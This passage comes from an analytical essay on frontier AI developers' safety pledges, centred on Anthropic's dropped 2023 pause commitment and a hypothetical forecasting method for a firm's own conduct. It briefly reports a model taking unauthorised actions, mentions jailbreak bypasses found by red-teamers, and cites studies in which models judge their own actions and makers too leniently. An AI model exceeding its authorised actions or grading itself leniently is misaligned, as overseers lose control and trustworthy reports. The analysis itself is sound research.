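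The companies did not act independently either. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, just before or around the summit in France, so the shared deadline probably explains the timing. The companies also borrow from each other, which can spread both good and bad practices. OpenAI acknowledges ideas from Anthropic and Meta in its 2025 framework. The broader clauses about rivals appeared at Anthropic in October 2024, at Google DeepMind in February 2025 and at OpenAI that April.

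Vague wording also makes some promises hard to check, and more time will not fix that. The Future of Life Institute notes that the 2026 calls for a pause do not define what would start one, what would end it or who would decide. If developers later disagree about whether a pause is due, each could refuse to stop and still claim to have kept its word.

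## Anthropic's pledge to pause, from 2023 to 2026

Of the promises described so far, Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause is the best documented publicly. The company has published the original policy, later versions with a log of changes, and its reasons for dropping the pledge in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, explained it at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), and critics argued with him and his colleagues in the comments. This openness makes Anthropic easier to criticise than a company that promised little and explained nothing, so the case can't show that Anthropic is less reliable than its rivals.

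### The promise and the ways out of it

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into "AI safety levels", a scale loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed its Claude 2 model at level 2, meaning the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise that risk, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon. Each higher level required stricter security and stronger safeguards.

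Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for their safety level. It would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in that computing power short of real danger, so that a model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test would still be short of danger at the next. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were, unless closer study showed that the test had been too cautious.

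Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause", which matters because a company that needs its next model to pay its bills can't afford to stop. Before each training run, staff would forecast how capable the new model would be, but they did not have to forecast whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause.

The "extreme emergency" exception described earlier would hardly have covered a commercial rival with a better model. Anthropic's example was a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

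Anthropic could also amend the policy. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, and Anthropic had to publish the change before it took effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental". The power to amend mattered more than the emergency clause because it allowed the board to remove the pledge without declaring an emergency.

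### How binding the pledge sounded

Anthropic presented the pledge as a serious constraint. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, calls the pledge perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy, which Anthropic was adopting unilaterally. When announcing the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until the 2026 revision, still opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

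Some employees apparently went further in private. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky posted his essay, recalls Anthropic staff telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to his ship's mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka is a critic of Anthropic and was recalling conversations from years before. But Karnofsky agrees that people could easily get this impression, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

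Habryka cited an exchange in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the policy as a clear commitment to pause. Hubinger replied that he had only been explaining the text, which did set out clear conditions for pausing. Whether the text might change, he said, was a separate matter. Habryka compared this to a website that assures users it will never share their private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them. The assurance would have been accurate at the time, but users would still have reason to feel misled.

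Staff also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. According to Karnofsky, some thought that level 3 security meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others assumed a much lower standard. He thinks the stricter standard was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the lower one without some of its main security work. Two employees who were both 90% sure that Anthropic would keep its promise could therefore have been predicting different things.

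### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which removed the general duty to pause. The table compares it with the 2023 version.

| Situation | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a dangerous model | Pause training or delay release | Explain the risks and benefits in regular public reports |
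| Other companies' models are just as dangerous | No excuse | Can count in favour of going ahead |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Same duty to pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Same duty to pause | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Same duty to pause | No fixed duty to delay |

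Anthropic still promises delays only for very advanced models, such as one that could fit two years of recent AI progress into a single year. If rivals' models are a major reason for going ahead despite a high risk, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.

Anthropic now promises least when it is in a close race with a careless rival, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. The new promise is therefore weaker than the old one, but it may also be a more accurate forecast of what Anthropic would do. Like the leading team in the race models, Anthropic expects to take more care when it has a long lead.

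Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the change to TIME by saying it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise identifies the company's main justification as a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what all frontier developers do.

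In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly as politicians turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

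Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Dropping the pledge openly was more honest, and it gave outsiders more to judge than the companies did when they quietly stopped reporting on their emissions targets.

The new version also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, let outside experts review it in some circumstances, and keep a public list of safety goals, which it can change. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished in October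 2026. This is a rare case of a developer stating its confidence before a deadline. However, "moderate" is not a numerical probability, Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal did not require it to give up a release.

### Pressure on the people who judge the tests

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with the evaluation group METR, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He began pushing for the revision a month later. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has unusual knowledge of the company and a strong interest in defending it.

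The old pledge would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone if it had concluded that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, which could have damaged the company severely. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to conclude that safeguards were on track. He adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

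The admission is more credible than the denial because it doesn't flatter his employer. He may be right that nobody made an unreasonable call, but he would find it hard to know, since research on the bias blind spot suggests that people can slant an ambiguous judgement without noticing. A better check would be for outsiders with no stake in the answer, such as external evaluators working inside the company, to judge the original results.

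The ambiguity that Anthropic described makes this pressure more dangerous. If a test clearly showed that a model could help make a weapon, managers could avoid a pause only by denying an obvious fact. When the results are ambiguous, they can choose the more convenient interpretation. They could then defend each decision individually, even if they chose that interpretation too often.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

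Karnofsky thinks promises work best when they set a difficult but achievable goal. His example is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Level 3 required strong protection against jailbreaks that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and he believes they would not have done so without the policy.

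Habryka doubted that this was much of a success. He estimated that about ten hours of effort would defeat any model's safeguards. Other commenters pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had excluded from those protections. The researchers behind the example said they had later found a way past the biological safeguards too, in roughly 40 hours, and that the flaw was fixed after they reported it. The policy seems to have produced real protection, though probably not enough to stop a determined expert.

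The next levels were much harder to meet. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years, and staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect those models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought the requirement had stopped motivating useful work, because staff could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope the deadline stayed far away.

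He also thinks that pausing alone would probably have done little good in the political climate of early 2026. Anthropic could no longer show that its models were safe, but it also couldn't convince others that they were dangerous, so a pause might have looked like a false alarm. Some rivals close behind would have treated it as an opportunity, and could have found it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He compares the situation to a game in which an offer of a draw is most credible when it comes from the leading player.

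Karnofsky includes his own company, Anthropic, in this pessimism, unlike most people in the holier-than-thou experiments, who made an exception for themselves. He does not believe that "any frontier AI company will actually unilaterally pause or slow" by a significant amount because of such a policy. He accepts that pausing unilaterally could be right in some future circumstances, and has a private document describing them. Others cannot check whether those circumstances have arrived until he publishes it.

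### What the critics had predicted

Habryka says he told Anthropic employees for years that no company could secure its models against state-backed hackers while developing AI at full speed. He predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. By his account, staff dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's security expert.

If Habryka remembers correctly, he forecast Anthropic's conduct better than many of its employees did, even though he was an outsider and they knew more about the company. He relied on a base rate, which is that almost no large computing project has kept out determined state hackers. The employees seem to have relied on their plans and intentions, as students do when they predict their exam results. But Habryka described his forecast after it had come true, and people remember their good forecasts more easily than their bad ones.

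He made his prediction because he thought Anthropic had promised something it could not do, and it did not depend on the company being greedy or weak-willed. Such a mistake is closer to misjudging a home improvement project than to overrating one's honesty. But under the 2023 policy, Anthropic was supposed to pause if it couldn't build the safeguards. Failing to foresee how hard security would be explains why a pause became likely, but not why the company withdrew its promise to pause.

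Habryka and Hubinger had also created a question about the policy on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. According to Habryka, the question contained no exception for Anthropic changing its commitments. This suggests that both once regarded the pledge as firm enough to bet on, although they may have overlooked the possibility that Anthropic would amend it.

Other critics argued that people had chosen careers partly because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what and who had relied on it. He also said he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, but in 2023 Anthropic had told the public to expect mostly incremental changes. Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic at the time, so his expectations can't show what its leaders believed.

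The critics and Karnofsky partly agree about how the pledge worked. It put pressure on the people judging the tests because a finding of danger would have had serious consequences. Removing those consequences may make Anthropic's risk reports more candid, as Karnofsky hopes, but it also means that Anthropic can report a high risk without having to pause.

### Delays that no policy required

Anthropic softened the revision slightly within weeks. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations where it had not promised to. In June the company argued that the world should have the "option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

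The company then paused or delayed its AI work several times. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) added that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and could not return to their old work until their new teams had met certain security standards. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had also withheld its Mythos model for four months.

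Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by late October the company had also filed to sell shares to the public. Public shareholders could make a long pause harder. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but shareholders could still sell their shares during a pause.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company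 also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, the delay could erase nearly half its lead. It would erase between an eighth and a quarter of a lead over a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind.

The benefit to everyone else may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the United States' lead over China, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Rivals can continue while Anthropic delays, and Anthropic can continue its smaller experiments. A company can therefore make a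 real sacrifice that hardly slows the race, which is roughly what Karnofsky feared when he argued against pausing alone.

### Had people become too pessimistic?

Semafor reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. The company seems to have underestimated its ability to delay, at least for a few weeks. The students in Toronto similarly predicted that they would cheat more than they did.

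Karnofsky's forecast was narrower and has mostly held up. He doubted that any developer would slow down significantly because of a policy like the 2023 one, and by November no such policy required Anthropic to do so. The six-week delay was also far shorter than the pause of perhaps several years that he thought the old requirements might demand, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would have accepted a pause that long.

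Anthropic also chose a relatively good moment to delay. OpenAI had already paused some of its work, and more than a thousand employees across the industry had called for a slower pace. Amodei writes of Anthropic's "commercial lead", so he did not think the company was falling behind. But the delay runs until January, so a rival could still test it by announcing a better model in early December.

Dropping the pledge may have made short delays easier. Under the old policy, a pause would have implied that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate for its models, which might have alarmed customers and investors. Now the company can describe a delay as extra caution. But Anthropic might equally have held back for longer if the pledge had still applied. Nobody can tell which is right from one company's history, because it's impossible to observe what Anthropic would have done under the other policy.

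Pessimistic forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. If leaders keep saying that no company can slow down alone, their staff have less reason to propose slowing down, and rivals have less reason to expect it. A developer that corrects its overconfidence by assuming it will always give in to pressure could therefore behave worse than it needed to.

### The promise to stop

Amodei predicted that Anthropic "would stop" if it lost faith that it could build AI safely, and in the same sentence called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The prediction remains untested because the company has not lost that faith.

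The prediction is also harder to check than the 2023 pledge, under which test results were supposed to trigger a pause. A pause would now depend on what leaders believe, and Karnofsky's account suggests that commercial pressure influences beliefs of that kind. Leaders under pressure might never reach the conclusion that would require them to stop, so they might never have to break the promise.

One of Amodei's reasons for not pausing is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Even if he decided that nobody knew how to build AI safely, he could still hold that view, and it would give him a reason to continue. He might answer that winning a race to build an uncontrollable system is worthless. Lifland and his colleagues already think developers should pause their research as soon as possible, so informed people can draw very different conclusions from the same evidence about whether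 to stop.

### Four readings of the revision

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge has at least four plausible explanations, and different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic misjudged its resolve | Confident forecasts from 2023 that it would pause, then reluctance once a pause looked expensive |
| It changed its mind for sound reasons | New facts that would have persuaded experts with no stake in the company |
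| It never meant the pledge to be binding | Private statements from 2023 that it would drop the pledge if necessary |
| Circumstances changed | A return to stronger promises if rivals or governments changed course |

Little in the public record suggests that Anthropic never meant the pledge to be binding. The company kept the right to amend its policy, and Hubinger says its strategy always depended on governments turning such policies into law. But the company described the rules for level 3 as "difficult, binding constraints", rejected the excuse that other companies were just as dangerous, and promised to arrange its finances for a pause. If its leaders privately expected to drop the pledge, they misled the public but did not overrate their own resistance to pressure.

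Circumstances did change. Karnofsky says companies first adopted these policies when hopes for strict regulation were near their peak, shortly before Britain's AI safety summit and a US executive order on AI. Anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected much more help from governments by 2026. But he also says the lack of regulation had long been apparent and did not prompt the revision. Competition was not new either, since the 2023 policy had already warned of a "race to the bottom".

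Anthropic's remaining promises offer a future test of this explanation. Anthropic has said it will delay as needed if it gains a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its close rivals adopt strong safeguards. If either happens and Anthropic proceeds without a needed delay, changed circumstances would no longer be a convincing explanation for what it did in 2026.

There is better evidence that Anthropic had sound reasons to change its mind. It learned from experience that its tests gave unclear results, which it could not easily have known in 2023. Habryka, who had no commercial reason to defend the company, agreed that its security goals were unachievable. But he thought this had been obvious from the start, so by his account the change corrected an old mistake rather than responded to new facts. Unclear results are also as good a reason to let outsiders interpret the tests as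 to remove the duty to pause. Anthropic chose the change that left it freer to compete, as a company would if competition had influenced its reasoning.

The explanation that best fits Anthropic's change in position between 2023 and 2026 is that it misjudged its own resolve. In a 2023 footnote, the company wrote that danger from other companies' models would not excuse danger from its own. In 2026 its chief scientist said that promising to stop alone made little sense while rivals raced ahead, and the new policy allowed the company to take those rivals' models into account. The leaders who wrote the footnote would probably have called this a failure if someone had described it to them in 2023.

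But Anthropic dropped the pledge before it required a pause. The company activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and wrote in version 3.1 that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, having to stop while less careful rivals continued. So nobody knows whether its resolve would have failed. It looks more as though Anthropic lowered its forecast of its own conduct after seeing what it might lose by pausing. If so, it was overconfident in 2023 and better calibrated in February 2026, though the November delay suggests that it may have overcorrected slightly.

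These explanations could also be true of different people. Some employees apparently believed that Anthropic had made a commitment it could not back out of, while Karnofsky expected major changes from the beginning. He notes that colleagues describe the revision differently because they understood the original goals differently. The most useful evidence would be records from 2023 of what the board expected a pause to cost and how likely it thought one was. Budgets would also help, because a company that sincerely expected to keep its promise would probably have worked out how to pay its staff and computing bills during a pause, and set money aside to do it.

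## How a developer could forecast its own conduct

Anthropic has not published any estimate by its board of the chance that the company would keep its 2023 pledge to pause. A developer that wants to know how well it can predict its own conduct needs to write down such an estimate before it comes under pressure. It could write a forecasting question with a date and a clear test of whether it kept its promise, and name the pressure under which the promise must hold. It could then find out how often developers kept comparable promises, ask outsiders for forecasts, and score all the forecasts afterwards.

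No experiment has tested this whole procedure on a company. The evidence comes from studies of the procedure's individual parts, mostly with students, so a developer would have to find out for itself how well the parts work together.

### A question the company can fail

A hypothetical developer, Larkspur, has promised eight weeks of safety tests before each release. It could ask, "If a rival releases a better model before 1 July 2027, will we finish all eight weeks of tests in our plan of 4 January before anyone outside the company can use our next model?" "Will we keep our promise to test properly?" would be a poor question because almost any amount of testing could pass as proper afterwards.

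The wording matters because companies rarely break promises outright. In Larkspur's question, access by any outsider counts as a release, so calling a model experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would not exempt it from the tests. The question also refers to the version of the plan in force on a fixed date, so Larkspur can't hide a broken promise by rewriting the plan. Someone outside Larkspur should decide what counts as a better model and whether the tests were complete. If no rival releases a better model in time, the question is void and no forecasts are scored.

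Larkspur may have a good reason to change its tests, such as a new method that finds the same dangers in six weeks. The question could allow a replacement if the outside judge approves it before the rival's release. After the release, Larkspur could too easily persuade itself that six weeks had always been enough.

Amodei's prediction that Anthropic "would stop" if it lost faith in building AI safely could also become a question that outsiders can check: "If evaluators working inside Anthropic report before 2028 that the company cannot control its most capable model, will Anthropic stop training stronger ones within 30 days?" This is narrower than what Amodei wrote, and Anthropic could reasonably disagree with the evaluators, but everyone would know when the condition had been met.

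### Naming the pressure

Larkspur should ask its staff for two forecasts, one for a quiet year and one for a year in which a rival releases first. If they answer 97% and 95%, the small difference is a warning that they may be underestimating the effect of competition. The students in the jigsaw experiment also wrongly thought that being in a group would not affect them.

The staff could then make the same two forecasts for a competitor. If they expect a rival's launch to lower the competitor's chance by 25 points and their own by two, they should have to explain the difference. A contract that forbids early release might explain it. If their only explanation is that Larkspur cares more about safety, they are probably making the exception for themselves that most people make.

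Before answering, leaders should also describe what they will want on the day of the rival's launch. Negotiators who did something similar predicted their own conduct more accurately. Listing obstacles, by contrast, did not make people less optimistic about their household projects.

### Starting from a base rate

People tend to forecast from their plans, even when they have a record to consult. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. They thought about how the work would go rather than how similar work had gone. They also explained their past experiences in ways that made the past seem less relevant, as NASA officials did when they dismissed the failure rate of uncrewed rockets.

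The Conversation's *The road to failure is paved with good intentions* describes the telephone survey about household projects and leisure activities. On average, people gave themselves a two-thirds chance of finishing within three months, and 31% finished. Anyone who knew the result of a similar earlier survey could have forecast the group's result better without knowing anything about the people in it.

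Larkspur therefore looks for promises that other companies made about safety and then had to keep while a rival was ahead. It finds 20, of which 12 held, so its base rate is 60%. (These cases are invented, and have nothing to do with the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments.)

The rate depends heavily on which promises Larkspur counts. Suppose it had also found 30 promises that never came under pressure, all of which held. Including them would raise the rate to 42 out of 50, or 84%, but most of that figure would come from companies that had no reason to break their word. Larkspur should also count promises that companies quietly stopped mentioning, as many did with their climate targets. The earlier table of AI promises would be a poor source because it mixes late documents with abandoned pledges.

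With only twenty cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 39% to 78%, even if the cases were independent and typical. This interval uses the Wilson method, which gives a slightly narrower range than the more cautious method used earlier for the Seoul companies. The staff's figure of 95% is well above this range, so either Larkspur is unlike most of the companies in the sample or its staff are too confident.

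Larkspur can adjust the base rate if it has a reason that most of the eight companies that failed could not have given. Enough cash to survive a year without a new model might qualify, but sincere leaders would not, since many of the failed companies presumably had them too. Suppose six of the 20 companies had that much cash and five of them kept their promise, compared with seven of the other 14. Larkspur, which also has the cash, could then argue for a starting estimate of 83%. But with only six cases, the interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so this estimate is much less certain than the one based on all 20 companies. Larkspur decides to keep 60% as its starting estimate and show the outsiders its accounts.

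### What outsiders add

Dunning reports that in one of his voting studies, 90% of the eligible students in a large psychology class said they would vote in a presidential election. Each gave another student some relevant information, such as how interested they were in the election, and these peers predicted that 67% would vote. The actual turnout was 61%, so the self-predictions were 29 points too high and the peer predictions were six points too high.

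In the study that compared people with strangers who knew five facts about them, the strangers predicted who would vote almost as well as the people themselves did. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.48 for the strangers' predictions and 0.51 for people's own, where 0 would mean that the predictions were useless for telling voters from non-voters and 1 would mean that they were perfect. Epley and Dunning have called self-knowledge a mixed blessing in prediction, because it helps people tell what they are more and less likely to do but comes with too high an estimate overall.

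Larkspur can ask its staff to rank the company's promises from most to least likely to be kept, and use the base rate to estimate how likely the promises are to be kept overall. An engineer who works on the tests may know that the biology tests always run late and the hacking tests never do. She is probably right about which promise is more likely to be broken, even if she is too optimistic about both.

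Outsiders predict even more accurately when they know the person well and the outcome matters. Dunning cites studies in which students' roommates and parents predicted how long the students' romances would last more accurately than the students did. He also cites a study in which US Navy sailors' peers predicted who would win early promotion better than the sailors themselves. For a developer, such outsiders might be former employees, auditors or people who have worked with its managers elsewhere, provided they don't own its shares.

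The outsiders also need the right information. Helzer and Dunning found that people rely on their own targets when predicting their performance, and think anyone else predicting it should do the same. So if Larkspur chooses what to tell its forecasters, it will be tempted to send its mission statement, when it should send its budget, its past release dates and a list of the tests it has postponed.

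Staff do know some things that outsiders don't, including their own doubts. Dunning describes research on students who went along with heavy drinking because they did not realise that others shared their reservations about it. Larkspur's employees could likewise each doubt the promise privately while thinking that everyone else believes in it. An anonymous poll might therefore produce a lower figure than a show of hands, and the difference would be worth reporting to the board.

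Outsiders can be badly wrong about a situation that nobody has seen before, as the psychiatrists were about Milgram's experiment. A developer therefore has reason to ask several outsiders separately and combine their answers with the base rate. Suppose Larkspur's outside forecasters average 70% and the base rate is 60%. Larkspur adopts the midpoint, 65%, as its official forecast.

### Scoring the forecasts

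The Brier score is the usual way to score a forecast of this kind. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the promise held and 0 if it broke. Lower scores are better, and squaring makes confident mistakes count heavily. A forecast of 95% scores (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025, if the promise holds, and 0.95², or about 0.90, if it breaks.

If the true chance is 60%, the 95% forecast can expect 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025, which is about 0.36.

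| Forecast | Score if the promise holds | Score if it breaks | Expected score if the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Outsiders, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Official forecast, 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Base rate, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Coin toss, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a true chance p and a forecast f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is 0.24 here, and no forecaster can remove it because it comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second term is the penalty for misjudging the odds. For the staff it is 0.35², or about 0.12, which brings their expected score to about 0.36, worse than the 0.25 they would get by forecasting 50%.

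The formula also explains why averaging is fairly safe. Under squared error, the average of two forecasts never scores worse than the average of their two scores. The averaged forecast may still do worse than the better forecast alone, but Larkspur doesn't know in advance which forecast is better.

However, a single result says very little about who forecast better. If the true chance is 60%, the promise will probably hold, and then the staff will get an almost perfect score and the base rate a mediocre one. With more promises, the better forecast becomes more likely to come out ahead:

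| Number of promises scored | Chance that 60% beats 95% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 95% |

These figures are for independent promises that each have a true 60% chance of being kept. A developer might face a serious test of its main promise once or twice a year, so it would need a decade or more to collect 20 results. It could learn faster by also forecasting whether it will keep smaller promises, such as publishing a report on time or giving a safety team the computing power it was promised. But small promises are easier to keep, so a company could be well calibrated about its deadlines and still overrate its resolve. Several developers could instead pool their results, preferably through a body they all trust.

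The staff's forecast would still be more accurate than the base rate if Larkspur's true chance were above 77.5%, which is just inside the interval from the 20 cases. The evidence therefore favours the lower forecast but doesn't prove the staff wrong.

A developer also controls the outcome it is forecasting, unlike someone forecasting rain. If Larkspur forecast a 5% chance of keeping its promise and then broke it, its Brier score would be nearly perfect. If it forecast 60% and kept its promise, it would get a worse score of 0.16. Paying managers for good Brier scores would give them a reason to forecast a broken promise and then break it. A company should use the scores only to evaluate its forecasters, and the people who decide on releases should gain nothing from them.

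### Whether forecasting changes conduct

Asking people to predict whether they will do a good deed can make them more likely to do it. Psychologists call this the self-prophecy effect, and Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999) reviewed 11 early tests of it in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*. In one, by Steven Sherman, 4% of people agreed when simply asked to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Sherman first asked another group to predict whether they would agree to such a request. In that group, 48% said they would, and 31% later did. Their forecasts were too high, but they would have been much further off if predicting had not made people more likely to agree.

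Another test gave students a chance to cheat on a take-home quiz. Of those who made no prediction, 29% stayed honest. Of those asked to predict whether they would cheat, 59% expected to be honest and 51% were. The test had only 81 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Some of the 11 tests found no effect. Making a prediction did not change turnout in a close US Senate election, where 87% of the comparison group voted anyway. It also did not change whether former students pledged money to their university, perhaps because they had received the same request every year and knew what they would do. Spangenberg and Greenwald suggest that the effect occurs mainly when people have too little experience to be sure how they will act. In a minor local election, making a prediction raised turnout among people who voted fairly often. Among those who rarely voted, 75% predicted that they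 would vote, but few did.

Later reviews put the average effect lower. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behavior* combined 116 tests and found an effect of 0.24. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, estimated 0.14 from 94 tests, with smaller effects in more carefully controlled studies. They note that another review, limited to health behaviour, found only 0.09. Questions that asked for a prediction seemed to work better than questions about intentions.

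If an effect of 0.14 carried over to Larkspur and followed a bell curve, forecasting would raise a 60% chance of keeping the promise to about 65%. The gain may be smaller, because the people in these studies had usually said nothing about the matter until a researcher asked them. A developer has already announced what it will do, so also asking it for a probability may add little.

A more serious worry is that a pessimistic forecast could make a company behave worse. *Predictions on the go* (Peetz, Simmons and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people randomly assigned to make optimistic predictions about when they would finish a project finished earlier than those assigned to make pessimistic ones. Larkspur's managers might similarly try less hard to protect the tests after reading that the company has a 35% chance of cutting them short.

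A developer could also use a low forecast as an excuse. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), a work of philosophy, describes a friend who agrees that he ought to spend a windfall on repairs, but predicts that he will gamble it away and says anyone who knows him would predict the same. He may be right, but he is speculating about his own conduct when it is his to decide. Larkspur would be doing much the same if it cut its tests and then pointed out that it had warned everybody.

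The comparison with a gambler is weaker for a company because the directors who make Larkspur's promise may not be the managers who have to keep it. The directors are therefore partly predicting other people's behavior, and people don't usually think it irresponsible to predict that someone else may give in. The gambler's forecast would also be useful if he acted on it by giving the money to his sister. His mistake is keeping the money after making the forecast.

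Larkspur could reduce both risks by keeping the promise separate from the forecast. The promise would still require eight weeks of tests in every case, with the same penalties whatever the forecast. The board and an outside auditor would see the forecast immediately, and the public would see it once the outcome was known. The delay would deprive the public of a warning, but it would also prevent Larkspur from preparing its excuse in advance. A developer that preferred to publish immediately could list the steps it was taking to raise the number alongside it.

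### Asking the company's own AI models

A developer's own AI models may be too lenient to serve as the outside forecasters, since in at least some tests models have judged themselves and their makers too favorably. They do have advantages, because they cost little to run, can read every internal document, and own no shares in the company.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* tested ten leading models on 4,500 examples, including ethical dilemmas and computer tasks. In one test, the researchers forced a model to click on a fraudulent link and then asked how risky the click was. Models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Because the action was the same both times, a difference in quality cannot explain the gap.

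Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in more detail in *Self-Attribution Bias*. The bias appeared when an action was shown earlier in the conversation as something the model had done, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Telling a model that an action was its own was not enough to produce the bias. A developer that tested a model as a judge on other people's work could therefore conclude that it was reliable, then find it more lenient when judging its own work.

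Larkspur's question is about the company's conduct rather than the model's, so another experiment is more relevant. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of AI companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in about 98% of its answers when they told it that it was ChatGPT, but in only 10% when they told it that it was Google's model.

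The researchers also asked GPT-4o and a Google model to rate a job applicant, a piece of security software and a medical chatbot, each linked to an AI model. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched the identity the researchers had assigned them. The differences were often small, such as 5.17 against 4.98 for the applicant, but even a small bias could matter when a test result is ambiguous.

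The three studies used older models, and none had a model forecast whether a company would keep a promise. Larkspur could test this by giving its model the same case file twice, once with Larkspur's name on it and once with a rival's, and comparing the forecasts. If they differed, the model would be favouring one of the companies. Removing all the names would help, though a capable model might still recognise its maker from the details.

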